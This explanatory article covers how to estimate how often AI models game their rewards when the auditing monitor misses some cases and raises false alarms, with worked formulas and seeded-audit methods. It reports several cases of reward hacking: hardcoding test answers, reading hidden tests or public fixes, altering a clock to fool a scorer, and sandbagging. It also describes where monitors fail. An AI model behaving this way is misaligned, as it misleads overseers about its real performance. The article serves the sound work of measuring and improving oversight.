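# Estimating how often AI systems game their reward when the auditor makes mistakes

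## What a reward-gaming rate counts, and the two ways an auditor errs

Reward gaming, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, happens when an AI system scores well on a measure of success without doing the task it stands for. Many systems are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is usually a proxy. Unit tests, which check a program's output on set inputs against expected answers, stand in for working code, and user ratings stand in for helpful conversation. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attributes reward gaming to measures that track human aims incompletely, so that a strategy nobody intended can still score highly.

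Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) for a function that counts the working days between two dates, and supplies three tests. Instead of writing the calendar arithmetic, the agent opens the test file, finds that the expected answers are 5, 22 and 261, and writes a function that returns those numbers for the three pairs of dates in the tests. All three tests pass, but the function is useless for any other pair. Programmers call this hardcoding. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 post by Jain for the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a real case in which an agent obtained hidden test files and hardcoded the error message they expected.

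Anyone choosing between models has reason to care how often each one games its reward. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared five models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI saw no clear trend with capability. Rogero reports that other groups did see trends, but in conflicting directions. Each group used its own tasks and its own way of detecting gaming, so it is hard to know how much of the conflict comes from the models.

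Developers want to know the rate so they can judge a change in training. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how one training run of the company's Laguna M.1 model rose 20% over a weekend on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, to about 64%. Other benchmarks showed no such jump. The staff suspected gaming and found the exploit. The jump was large enough to look absurd, but a two-point gain from the same cause would probably have been mistaken for progress.

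The rate also affects whether a benchmark score is believable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes it half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were discarded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

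### The counts behind the rate

A gamed output earns reward or passes its check without doing the intended task, under a definition that the investigators fix before the audit. The definition includes passing a check because a model under evaluation receives no reward for its score, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out. People still call gaming an evaluation reward hacking by convention. Any output that is not gamed is an honest output, even if it fails a test because, for example, the agent attempted the calendar arithmetic but mishandled leap years.

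The auditor is the whole procedure that labels an output gamed or honest. It may be a person, a language model, a rule (such as flagging any run that edits the test files) or a chain of these. The true rate, π, is the share of outputs that are gamed. The apparent rate, p, is the share that the auditor flags. The two can differ because an auditor can miss a gamed output or raise a false alarm on an honest one. Sensitivity, Se, also known as recall in machine learning, is the probability that the auditor flags a gamed output. Specificity, Sp, is the probability that the auditor clears an honest output, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − Sp.

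Suppose 2% of 10,000 outputs are gamed, and the auditor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. These rates are realistic. The best language-model monitors that METR (2025) tested on MALT, a dataset of agent transcripts labelled for reward hacking and related behaviour, caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The counts in this example are as follows.

| | Gamed | Honest | Total |
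|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Cleared | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity comes from the first column (160 of 200) and specificity from the second (9,310 of 9,800). The apparent rate comes from the totals on the right (650 of 10,000, or 6.5%) and is more than three times the true rate. The auditor correctly clears 95% of the honest outputs, but there are 49 honest outputs for every gamed one, so false alarms outnumber correct flags by about three to one.

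Sensitivity and the share of flags that are correct are easy to confuse because both have 160 as the numerator. The share of correct flags is 160 of 650, or about 25%. An investigator can calculate this by rereading all 650 flagged outputs, but will learn nothing about the 40 gamed outputs that the auditor missed, which are among the 9,350 outputs nobody has reread. The confirmed rate is the share of all outputs that the auditor flagged and a second review upheld as gamed. If the second reviewer makes no mistakes, the confirmed rate here is 1.6%. From the same audit, an investigator could therefore report the flagged share, 6.5%, or the confirmed rate, 1.6%, when the true rate of gaming is 2%.

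### Choosing the unit

Investigators must choose which unit to count as an "output". A run, or trajectory, is one whole attempt at a task, from the instructions to the final submission. A turn is a single message or action within a run. If 200 of 10,000 runs contain one gamed turn each, and every run has 20 turns, the same behaviour gives a rate of 2% per run and 0.1% per turn. Some auditors, such as AISI's monitor, label both whole trajectories and individual actions.

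An auditor's error rates also depend on the unit, and a rate measured per turn can be very different from the rate per run. Suppose an auditor wrongly flags 5% of honest turns, and a run counts as flagged if any of its turns is flagged. If the errors are independent, an honest run of 20 turns has only a 36% chance (0.95^20) of receiving no flags, so the auditor's specificity is 95% per turn but 36% per run.

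Measuring sensitivity separately for each type of gaming creates a similar problem. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of hardcoded answers and 60% of edits to test files. If 150 of the 200 gamed runs involve only hardcoding and 50 involve only edits, it catches 165 runs, a sensitivity of 82.5%. If the mix is reversed, it catches 135, or 67.5%. Some runs may also contain both types, which gives the auditor two chances to catch them. A single run in METR's dataset can carry several labels, and AISI sometimes saw models try more than one method of cheating in a single trajectory. Estimating a rate per run requires a sensitivity per run, which can't be calculated from the figures per type without knowing how the types mix and overlap.

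The rate also depends on the denominator, since the share of all runs that involve gaming differs from the share of successful runs that do. It depends too on whether failed attempts count. AISI counts all attempts, while the definition above counts only outputs that earn reward or pass the check. If an agent searches for the answer key, fails to find it and submits nothing useful, AISI counts the attempt, but the definition above classes the output as honest. The two counts can differ widely. When METR examined runs of OpenAI's o3 model on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it found far more reward hacking by reading every run in the affected task families than by looking only at suspiciously high scores, because many attempts had failed.

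Even with the unit settled, a rate depends on the tasks and prompts used, so a model such as o3 has no true rate apart from those conditions. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its suite of software tasks, and in every run on one RE-Bench task. Jain notes that hacking attempts increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

### Disputes about the definition are not auditor errors

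Two people can agree on everything an agent did in a run and still disagree about whether to count it as reward hacking. In one METR task, which asks for a scaffold to solve programming-contest problems, the agent often wrongly assumed that it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training may have instilled the habit, but conceded that it was unclear whether trying to read nonexistent answers is cheating. In another task, the instructions allow only a few operations from a software library, and models often scored well by using forbidden ones. METR left that task out of its count of reward hacking because the models might have forgotten the instruction.

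More evidence about the auditor would not settle either case, because both depend on what π should refer to, and changing that changes the true rate itself. An auditor error, by contrast, is a verdict that departs from a definition already in force. A rough test is whether a careful reader with the full transcript and the written definition could say which verdict is correct. If so, a wrong verdict is an auditor error and belongs in the sensitivity or the specificity. If not, the definition is incomplete.

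The distinction matters because gaps in the definition can change the rate more than the auditor's mistakes do. In the running example, those mistakes roughly triple the rate. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) classed 2.1% of Claude Code's runs as hardcoded and a further 20.7% as "heuristic solutions" of disputed status. Counting the disputed runs as reward gaming would raise the rate about elevenfold, from 2.1% to 22.8%.

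Confusing a difference in definition with an auditor's error also spoils any attempt to measure the auditor. If the people who label the test cases count heuristic solutions as gamed and the auditor's instructions exempt them, the auditor will seem to miss many cases when it has only followed a different rule. The remedy is to write down the definition before the audit, with a ruling on each borderline category found in a pilot reading, and to publish separate counts for the disputed categories so that readers who would rule differently can recalculate the total.

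### How published rates come about

Today, investigators usually have a language model read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones. People then review some or all of the flagged transcripts, and the investigators publish a percentage.

METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reports each stage. A monitor based on GPT-5 read 385 runs and flagged 27, an apparent rate of 7.0%. Manual review upheld 14 of the 27, a confirmed rate of 3.6%, which METR reports as approximately 4%. Scoring those 14 runs as failures lowered the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also ran the monitor on already known reward hacks from other models, and it caught 95% of them at a similar threshold. Most published rates lack this last figure. It gives some reason to think that few of the 358 runs the monitor cleared were gamed, provided GPT-5.1-Codex-Max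 games its tasks in ways that resemble the older examples.

AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had identified by hand, though it does not report the resulting miss rate in its post. It asks readers to treat its percentages as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook some cheating, but they are lower bounds only if false alarms are few. The auditor in the running example overlooks a fifth of all gaming and still reports three times the true rate because of false alarms.

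The most widely repeated figure of 2026, 63%, is less well supported. It comes from Cursor, which built an agent to audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from real bugs that the maintainers of public code repositories have since fixed. The auditor saw the problem statement and the full run, but not whether the run had passed, and judged whether the model had retrieved the known fix. It found that in 57% of runs the model had located the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and that in 9% it had found the fix in the repository's version history. The 63% is the share of successful resolutions, not of all runs, in which the model retrieved the fix. Rogero's report for MIRI repeats the 63% and cites Cursor's post for it.

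Jain's post does not report the auditor's sensitivity or specificity. It mentions no human review of the flags and no test on runs already known to be gamed or not. Hiding the pass or fail result was sensible because it kept the auditor from inferring gaming from success, but it does not show how often the auditor was wrong.

As independent evidence, the post reports that Cursor reran the benchmark with the version history removed and internet access restricted, and the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. So access to the fixes was inflating the score, but the drop does little to confirm the 63%. If the 63% is right and the audited runs passed at the same 87.1%, about 55% of all runs both passed and retrieved the fix. Had all of those runs depended on retrieval, the score would have fallen to about 32%. Either the model could have solved most of those bugs unaided and looked up the answer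 anyway, or the auditor flagged too many runs, or some of each.

The rate also depends on what counts as gaming. Jain grants that some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses the context around a codebase, and that broad access may then be part of the task. A reader who considers looking up a public fix ordinary engineering would put the gaming rate far below 63% without disputing any verdict.

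Even under Cursor's definition, the true rate of gaming could fall within a wide range because the auditor's error rates are missing. An auditor with the error rates of the running example would flag 63% of resolutions if about 77% were truly gamed. An auditor that caught every gamed resolution but also flagged a fifth of the honest ones would flag the same 63% if about 54% were gamed. Having people check some of the verdicts, both flagged and cleared, would have helped narrow the range.

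## How missed gaming and false alarms distort the measured rate

The gap between 6.5% and 2% in the running example follows from a formula that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. Pick one output at random. It can end up flagged in two ways. It may be gamed, which has probability π, and the auditor then flags it with probability Se. Or it may be honest, which has probability 1 − π, and the auditor then flags it by mistake with probability 1 − Sp. No output is both gamed and honest, so the apparent rate is the sum of the two:

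p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

In the example, 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.065, which matches the 6.5% in the table of counts. A real audit would measure a rate close to this, with some variation due to chance.

Se and Sp can vary across outputs. For example, an auditor may easily catch crude gaming but rarely catch subtle gaming. The formula still holds if Se is the average over the gamed outputs in the audit and Sp is the average over the honest ones.

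Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test gave a false positive for one of 32 people without HIV, a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. At that rate, about seven of the 12 positives would be false. The corrected estimate of the true rate is 2.4%, less than half the measured rate. But one error in 32 people is little evidence for the false-alarm rate, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

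### Why false alarms dominate when gaming is rare

Collecting the terms that contain π turns the formula into a straight line:

p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)π

For the auditor in the running example, this is p = 5% + 0.75π. If a model never gamed its reward, the auditor would still flag about 500 of its 10,000 outputs, so no improvement in the model could bring the apparent rate below 5%.

When gaming is rare, misses can distort the measured rate much less than false alarms can. If 2% of outputs are gamed, an auditor that misses all of them lowers the measured rate by only 2 percentage points, while false alarms can come from the other 98%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where language models label a daily sample of content to estimate how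 much of what users see breaks the rules. If the true rate is 0.1%, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong.

Improving an auditor can make the apparent rate less accurate. Suppose an engineer improves the auditor in the running example until it catches every gamed output, but its false-alarm rate stays the same. The apparent rate rises from 6.5% to 6.9%, further from the true 2%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% while leaving sensitivity at 80% would instead lower the apparent rate to about 2.6%. For this reason, the Pinterest team writes its labelling prompts to minimise false alarms, subject to a minimum sensitivity.

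When gaming is rare, a single flag is also weak evidence of it. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, work through a herd of 118 cattle in a part of England where bovine tuberculosis is rare. One animal had tested positive on a skin test, and from this they estimate that just under 1% of the herd was infected. Government policy then called for a blood test on the rest, with a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 96.5%. An animal that tested positive on this test would have had only a 20% chance of being infected. Similarly, if a model rarely games its tasks, a flagged transcript can be more likely to be a false alarm than a real case of gaming.

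### The rate at which the errors cancel

The bias of the raw count is the share of outputs that the auditor wrongly flags minus the share that it wrongly clears:

p − π = (1 − Sp)(1 − π) − (1 − Se)π

In the running example this is 4.9% − 0.4% = 4.5 points. As gaming becomes more common, there are fewer honest outputs to flag by mistake and more gamed ones to miss, so the bias shrinks, passes through zero and turns negative. Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for π gives the crossing point:

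π = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp)

For the auditor in the running example, misses and false alarms cancel out when the true rate of gaming is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. If 2,000 of 10,000 outputs are gamed, the auditor misses 400 of them and wrongly flags 400 of the 8,000 honest ones, so it flags 2,000 in total. The flagged share overstates the true rate when that rate is below 20% and understates it when it is above 20%. For example, a true rate of 50% would be measured as 42.5%.

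The crossing point, where the measured rate equals the true rate, can be almost anywhere, depending on the relative size of the two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75%. An auditor with very few false alarms has a crossing point near zero, so its raw counts will nearly always be too low.

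Without both error rates, nobody can tell whether a published raw rate is too high or too low. AISI's percentages are lower bounds only if the true rates lie above its monitor's crossing point. A monitor with the running example's error rates would report AISI's 14.1% for GPT-5.4 if the true rate were about 12%. On tasks designed to elicit gaming, true rates may well be high enough for the measured rates to be too low. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports gaming rates from 20.8% to 76.1% for six agents, with each rate averaged over the verdicts of two language-model judges. Averaging does not remove the bias, because it gives the same rate as a single judge with the two judges' average sensitivity and average specificity.

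The apparent rate can match the true rate even when the auditor misjudges some individual outputs. At the crossing point, where both rates are 20%, one in five flags is false and the auditor misses one in five gamed outputs.

### What a second review removes

If people check every flag and make no mistakes, the second term of the formula disappears. The confirmed rate is then Se·π, which is too low unless the auditor catches every case of gaming.

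*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, used language models to read every trial. The investigators counted only findings they had checked by hand against the commands, the instructions and the grader. They left out eleven borderline cases, which they listed separately. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 suspicious runs by hand. They described the result as a lower bound because, apart from some spot checks, they assumed that the runs their detectors had cleared contained no gaming.

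A lower bound doesn't show how much higher the true rate may be. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), which tests whether models can write faster code for graphics processors, two language-model judges read 453 programs that had already passed hidden correctness tests and beaten the speed baseline. The audit confirmed six hacks, or 1.3%. If the judges caught 80% of the hacks, the true number is probably seven or eight, but if they caught only 20%, it is about 30, or 6.6%.

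A sensitivity of 20% is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language-model judges that monitor customer-transaction agents, measured a recall of about 0.18 to 0.22. On one dataset, the judge flagged nothing. The study concludes that a flagged rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate. It measured recall per failure pattern, but the formula needs recall per turn, so the study offers its corrections only as illustrations. Simple arithmetic still supports its conclusion. If 10% of outputs are bad and a judge catches a fifth of them with no false alarms, it flags 2% of outputs on average and has a 13% chance of flagging none in a sample of 100.

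The undercount is guaranteed only if the second reviewer rejects nearly all false alarms. In the running example, a reviewer who wrongly upholds 10% of the 490 false alarms adds 49 to the 160 correct flags, and the confirmed rate becomes 2.09%, slightly above the true rate. A reviewer could easily make this many mistakes by reading the auditor's explanation first and tending to go along with it.

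### Comparisons shrink

Readers often care more about how a model's rate compares with another's than about the rate itself. Suppose the auditor from the running example checks two models, one that games 1% of its outputs and another that games 4%. It flags 5.75% of the first model's outputs and 8.0% of the second's, so a fourfold difference in gaming looks like a 1.4-fold difference.

Ratios are distorted most because both measured rates include the 5% floor. Subtracting one rate from the other removes the floor, but the measured difference is still 2.25 points when the true difference is 3. If the auditor has the same error rates on both models, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, here 0.75. Confirmed rates would be 0.8% and 3.2%, which keeps the fourfold ratio but shrinks the difference to 2.4 points.

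Statisticians call the factor Se + Sp − 1 Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that investigators comparing models should choose the judge with the highest J. They describe two language-model judges tested on 1,000 labelled responses, of which 8.3% were safety violations. Judge A had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 85%, while judge B had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 92%. B was right more often (90% against 85%) because most responses were harmless and B raised fewer false alarms. But B would shrink a true difference between models to 49% of its size, whereas A would shrink it to 61%.

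Collot and colleagues' advice needs a qualification when gaming is rare, because A's extra false alarms also add noise to its counts. Comparing the shrunken difference with the sampling noise suggests that B would be slightly better at telling apart two models that both game about 2% of the time, and that A is better only above roughly 7%. The simulations used to support the advice drew true rates from 1% to 50%, mostly well above the range where B would be better.

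If sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate, J is zero and the auditor flags the same share of outputs however often the model games its reward. If sensitivity is lower, J is negative. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model judge the task description, the agent's transcript and the recorded outcome, and asked whether the agent had hacked its reward. The judge missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, which makes J about −0.28. At those rates, it would flag 62.5% of the runs from a model that never gamed its tasks but only 35% from one that always did, so the worse model would look better. The test used a small sample, and other auditors do far better, but it shows why a plausible-looking judge needs testing before anyone ranks models with it.

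### When the auditor's errors differ between models

If J is positive and the auditor's error rates are the same for both models, its mistakes shrink the measured difference between the models but, chance aside, can't reverse it. If the error rates differ, the measured difference is off by the difference between the biases in the two measured rates, which can be larger than the effect under study.

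*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows this for a comparison between prompts, where the same algebra applies. Six models answered questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, and an automatic scorer labelled each reply for unsupported claims. The scorer agreed with a reference rater on 92% of a balanced sample of 288 replies, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. On 300 matched cases, the scorer's rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 percentage points higher when the follow-up prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when it was neutral. The reference rater's labels gave a difference of 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

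The reference rater was a language model, so the 2.3-point figure may not be correct, although a second rater from another developer produced the same figure. The false-alarm rates for individual prompts are also uncertain, because each is based on only 20 to 38 replies, and a statistical test did not rule out that they were all equal. The matched comparison is better evidence of a distortion.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where two language-model judges reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B according to the answer key, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than for Qwen (0.38 and 0.53). The confidence intervals around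 the raw differences excluded zero, so a reader would have had no sign that the ranking was wrong.

Even when people confirm the flags, the measured rates can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A games 3% of its outputs and the auditor catches 80% of them, while model B games 5% and the auditor catches 44%. The confirmed rates are 2.4% for A and 2.2% for B, so B looks slightly more honest even though it games more. The 44% is realistic. In *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a judge caught that share of hacks when it could see an agent's actions but not its reasoning. The order reverses whenever the ratio between the two sensitivities (here 1.82) is larger than the ratio between the two true rates (1.67), so even a modest gap in sensitivity is enough when models game at similar rates.

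Such gaps are likely when one model writes out its intentions and another doesn't. *OWE-Bench* partly guards against this by counting an exploit only when the commands themselves show its purpose. Its reviewers may use a model's stated reasoning as support but never require it, because models differ widely in how much of their reasoning they reveal. This makes the standard of proof more even, though an auditor could still find one model's commands harder to interpret than another's.

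### When a rate falls after training

The same thing can happen to a single model between two audits. Suppose a model games 400 of 10,000 outputs, 320 by hardcoding answers and 80 by subtler methods. The auditor catches 90% of the hardcoding and 40% of the subtler gaming, so it finds 288 + 32 = 320 gamed outputs, a confirmed rate of 3.2%. The developer then trains the model against hardcoding. If the model switches entirely to the subtler methods and still games 400 outputs, the auditor finds only 160 of them, and the confirmed rate halves to 1.6% while the true rate stays at 4%.

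The confirmed rate can also exaggerate a real reduction in gaming from training. If training removed all the hardcoding and nothing replaced it, 80 gamed outputs would remain and the auditor would find 32. The confirmed rate would fall tenfold, although true gaming fell only fivefold. The risk is greatest when developers train against the auditor's verdicts, because the gaming that remains is then the kind the auditor misses.

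Gaming may also shift to tasks outside the audit. Gabor and colleagues found that rates fell over successive Anthropic reasoning models, but they note that models hack less on problems they can solve, so hacking measured on a fixed benchmark may have moved to harder tasks. A perfect auditor would report the same decline, so this problem comes from the choice of tasks.

The measured rate can change because the auditor changed, even if the model didn't. If an update to the language model behind the auditor lowers its false-alarm rate from 5% to 3%, the apparent rate in the running example drops from 6.5% to about 4.5% with no change in the outputs. For this reason, when their daily figures rise suddenly, Dobi and colleagues rerun the labelling on the same sample and send the most influential positives to experts before accepting that anything has changed. Anyone who has kept the outputs from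 an earlier audit can do a similar check by running the current auditor on both the old and new outputs. This accounts for changes in the auditor, but it can't show whether the model's remaining gaming has become harder to detect.

The table below gives the expected apparent and confirmed rates for three auditors, assuming a second review without errors. The first auditor is the one from the running example. The second has the same false-alarm rate but catches only 44% of gamed outputs, and the third catches 80% with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At a true rate of 0.1%, even the third auditor's apparent rate is more than ten times the true rate. At 5% it is almost exactly right, but only because that auditor's missed gaming and false alarms happen to cancel out at a true rate of about 4.8%.

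| True rate | Apparent (Se 80%, Sp 95%) | Confirmed (Se 80%, Sp 95%) | Apparent (Se 44%, Sp 95%) | Confirmed (Se 44%, Sp 95%) | Apparent (Se 80%, Sp 99%) | Confirmed (Se 80%, Sp 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.08% | 0.08% | 5.04% | 0.04% | 1.08% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 0.80% | 5.39% | 0.44% | 1.79% | 0.80% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 4.00% | 6.95% | 2.20% | 4.95% | 4.00% |
| 20% | 20.00% | 16.00% | 12.80% | 8.80% | 16.80% | 16.00% |

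## Measuring how much gaming the auditor catches, using outputs known to be gamed

The calculations so far assume that the auditor's sensitivity is known, but an ordinary audit doesn't measure it, because nobody rereads the outputs the auditor cleared. In the running example, reviewers who checked every flag would confirm the same 160 gamed outputs whether the auditor had missed 10 others (a sensitivity of 94%), 40 (80%) or 640 (20%).

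In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues scored seven language-model judges on 308 submissions from two coding agents, and counted 12 of the submissions as reward hacking. They assumed that any submission no detector flagged was honest, so a hack that every detector missed couldn't lower any judge's score. If there were eight such hacks, a judge that caught 10 of the 12 known ones would have a measured sensitivity of 83% but a true sensitivity of 50%.

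GPT-5, one of the judges, caught 10 of the 12 hacks. Both misses came from one problem with an incorrect test case. The judge saw the problem statement and the final code but not the tests, so code written to reproduce the wrong expected answer could look like an honest mistake. Gabor and colleagues call the case debatable. GPT-5 caught every hack on problems with sound tests, and they conclude that language-model judges are highly effective on such problems. But their published rates imply that only four of the hacks were on those problems.

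Catching four out of four gamed outputs is weak evidence that an auditor rarely misses them. If an auditor misses a share m of gamed outputs, its chance of catching all n in a test is (1 − m)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect score (a one-sided 95% bound). This bound is 53% for an auditor that catches all four, and about 22% for one that catches 12 out of 12.

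Reviewing some of the cleared outputs as well helps only if investigators weight them correctly. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built language-model "scanners" that read agents' transcripts for four kinds of benchmark flaw, including leaked answers and unclear answer formats. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people review 25 flagged and 25 cleared transcripts. The GPT-5.4 scanner had flagged 14 of the 20 transcripts in which reviewers confirmed an unclear answer format, an apparent sensitivity of 70%. But the reviewers had read a much larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the cleared ones, so each missed flaw they found represented about seven times as many transcripts as each flaw the scanner caught. Weighting for this lowered the estimate to 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%.

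### The cost of finding gamed outputs at random

An investigator could instead have people label a random sample of outputs and check how many of the gamed ones the auditor had flagged. This works when gaming is common. At a true rate of 1%, though, people would have to label about 10,000 outputs to find 100 gamed ones. If each output takes ten minutes to read, that is nearly 1,700 hours.

Mohl and colleagues aimed for about 100 verified positives per scanner, and calculated that this would require screening about 1,000 transcripts even if a tenth contained the flaw. To save effort, they reviewed more of the flagged transcripts, but they still found only 62 positives for leaked answers and between 10 and 20 for each of the other three flaws. Their GPT-5.4 scanner for tool failures had an estimated sensitivity of 74%, but the interval ran from 42% to 100% because the estimate was based on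 only 10 positives.

Labelling a random sample also requires very accurate reviewers. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 outputs, 100 of them gamed, and recognise every gamed one but wrongly label 1% of the honest ones as gamed. Their list of "gamed" outputs contains 100 real cases and 99 honest outputs. An auditor with the running example's error rates would flag 80 of the real cases and about five of the honest outputs, so its measured sensitivity would be 43% instead of 80%. Reading all 199 a second time would remove most of the mistakes but add work.

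Seeding avoids most of this labelling. Investigators mix outputs they already know are gamed into the audit and count how many the auditor flags. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers have long planted faults in programs to check whether their tests detect them (Xue, 2026, *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*). The share flagged applies to natural gaming only as far as the seeded outputs resemble it.

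### Running a seeded audit

Suppose a team adds 200 seeds to the 10,000 outputs of the running example. The work goes in this order:

1. List the kinds of gaming that the written definition covers. A pilot reading of ordinary outputs will supply some of them and published cases will supply others, such as hardcoded answers, edited test files and tampered clocks.

2. Obtain examples of each kind, preferably from several tasks and models. Examples that helped the team write or tune the auditor's instructions shouldn't be used again as seeds. One of Mohl and colleagues' scanners, which looked for guessable answers, had a sensitivity of 98% on the transcripts they used for development and 44% on a separate test set. The test set also contained different benchmarks, and some other scanners did no worse on it, so tuning may not explain the whole drop.

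3. Verify each example. Someone who didn't make it should confirm that it meets the definition and rerun the check to make sure that it passes. An agent that opened the answer file and still failed the task is no use as a seed, because its output counts as honest. The reviewer should decide before seeing the auditor's verdict. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, followed this order when they tested an AI auditor on 12 defective program proofs and a clean version of each. The expert's review of all 12 pairs took about an hour.

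4. Match the seeds to ordinary outputs in length, format and task. Otherwise the auditor may react to some trace of how the team made them. When METR prompted models to misbehave, it had a language model delete any mention of the prompt from their reasoning. It then put the reasoning from ordinary runs through the same editor, so that the editing itself wouldn't distinguish the two groups.

5. Insert the seeds at random positions, without telling the auditor or the people running it which outputs they are or how many there are. In an early version of Xue's test, the prompts told the auditors that exactly one record or step contained a defect, although some cases contained two. When the auditors reported only one, it was unclear whether they had overlooked the other or had taken the prompt as a limit.

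6. Run the audit unchanged, with the same model, instructions, threshold and second review. Small changes can matter a lot. When Xue's prompt named the rule to check, one auditor's recall rose from 30% to 83% and another's from 32% to 93%. If a second reviewer upholds 90% of correct flags, the sensitivity of the whole procedure is 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%, and this is the figure to use with a confirmed rate.

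7. Count the catches by kind. The auditor might catch 92 of 100 hardcoded answers, 48 of 60 edited test files and 20 of 40 tampered clocks. That makes 160 of 200, or 80%, but the total depends on how many seeds of each kind the team chose to include.

8. Remove the seeds before calculating the rate of gaming. The auditor has flagged 810 of 10,200 outputs, or 7.9%. Without the seeds it has flagged 650 of 10,000, which is the 6.5% that belongs in the report.

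### Where the seeds come from

The most realistic seeds are natural outputs that people have already confirmed as gamed. METR's MALT dataset has 103 such runs among 10,919 transcripts from 21 models. METR found them by looking for implausible scores, searching for keywords such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using language models to classify some transcripts, and people then reviewed each one. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best monitor caught 87% of the reward hacking. If this figure comes from all 103 runs, its 95% interval is about 80% to 92%.

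The 87% is probably too high because of how METR found these runs. A keyword search is good at finding runs in which the agent writes out what it is doing, and a language-model classifier finds the kinds of run that a language-model monitor can recognise. METR's monitors also missed a few obvious hacks that METR found by other means. In one, the agent was asked to make a program run faster and instead altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. A monitor based on o4-mini rated the run 0 out of 10 for suspicion and wrote that the agent had not manipulated the scoring or the timers.

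MALT's unread transcripts may also contain undetected reward hacking. The dataset includes 8,229 runs that METR presumes to be benign but has not reviewed by hand, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That is about 490 runs, nearly five times the number of confirmed reward hacks. Some of these runs may instead involve other behaviour that the dataset labels, such as giving up early.

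Natural cases are scarce, so an investigator might prompt a model to game its task. METR tried this and reports that it did not work very well. The 1,505 prompted runs in MALT instead contain behaviour related to sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They all came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR tried followed such instructions far less often. The best monitor caught 78% of the sandbagging at the same false-alarm rate, but this is weak evidence of how well it would catch reward gaming. Hiding the agents' reasoning made sandbagging noticeably harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking, probably because a hack usually appears in the code.

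Another approach is to change the agent's situation so that gaming becomes easy. Mohl and colleagues put the correct solutions to benchmark tasks into agents' standing instructions, told the agents not to reveal them, and hid those instructions from the scanners. Every agent had the answer, but few transcripts clearly showed this. Many agents did the task in good faith, and some failed it with a solution of their own. In other variants, the prompt told agents to announce that they knew the answer or to search for it online. The scanners nearly always flagged these variants, but Mohl and colleagues considered those runs much less realistic. They used the synthetic runs only to develop the scanners and left them out of the published error rates.

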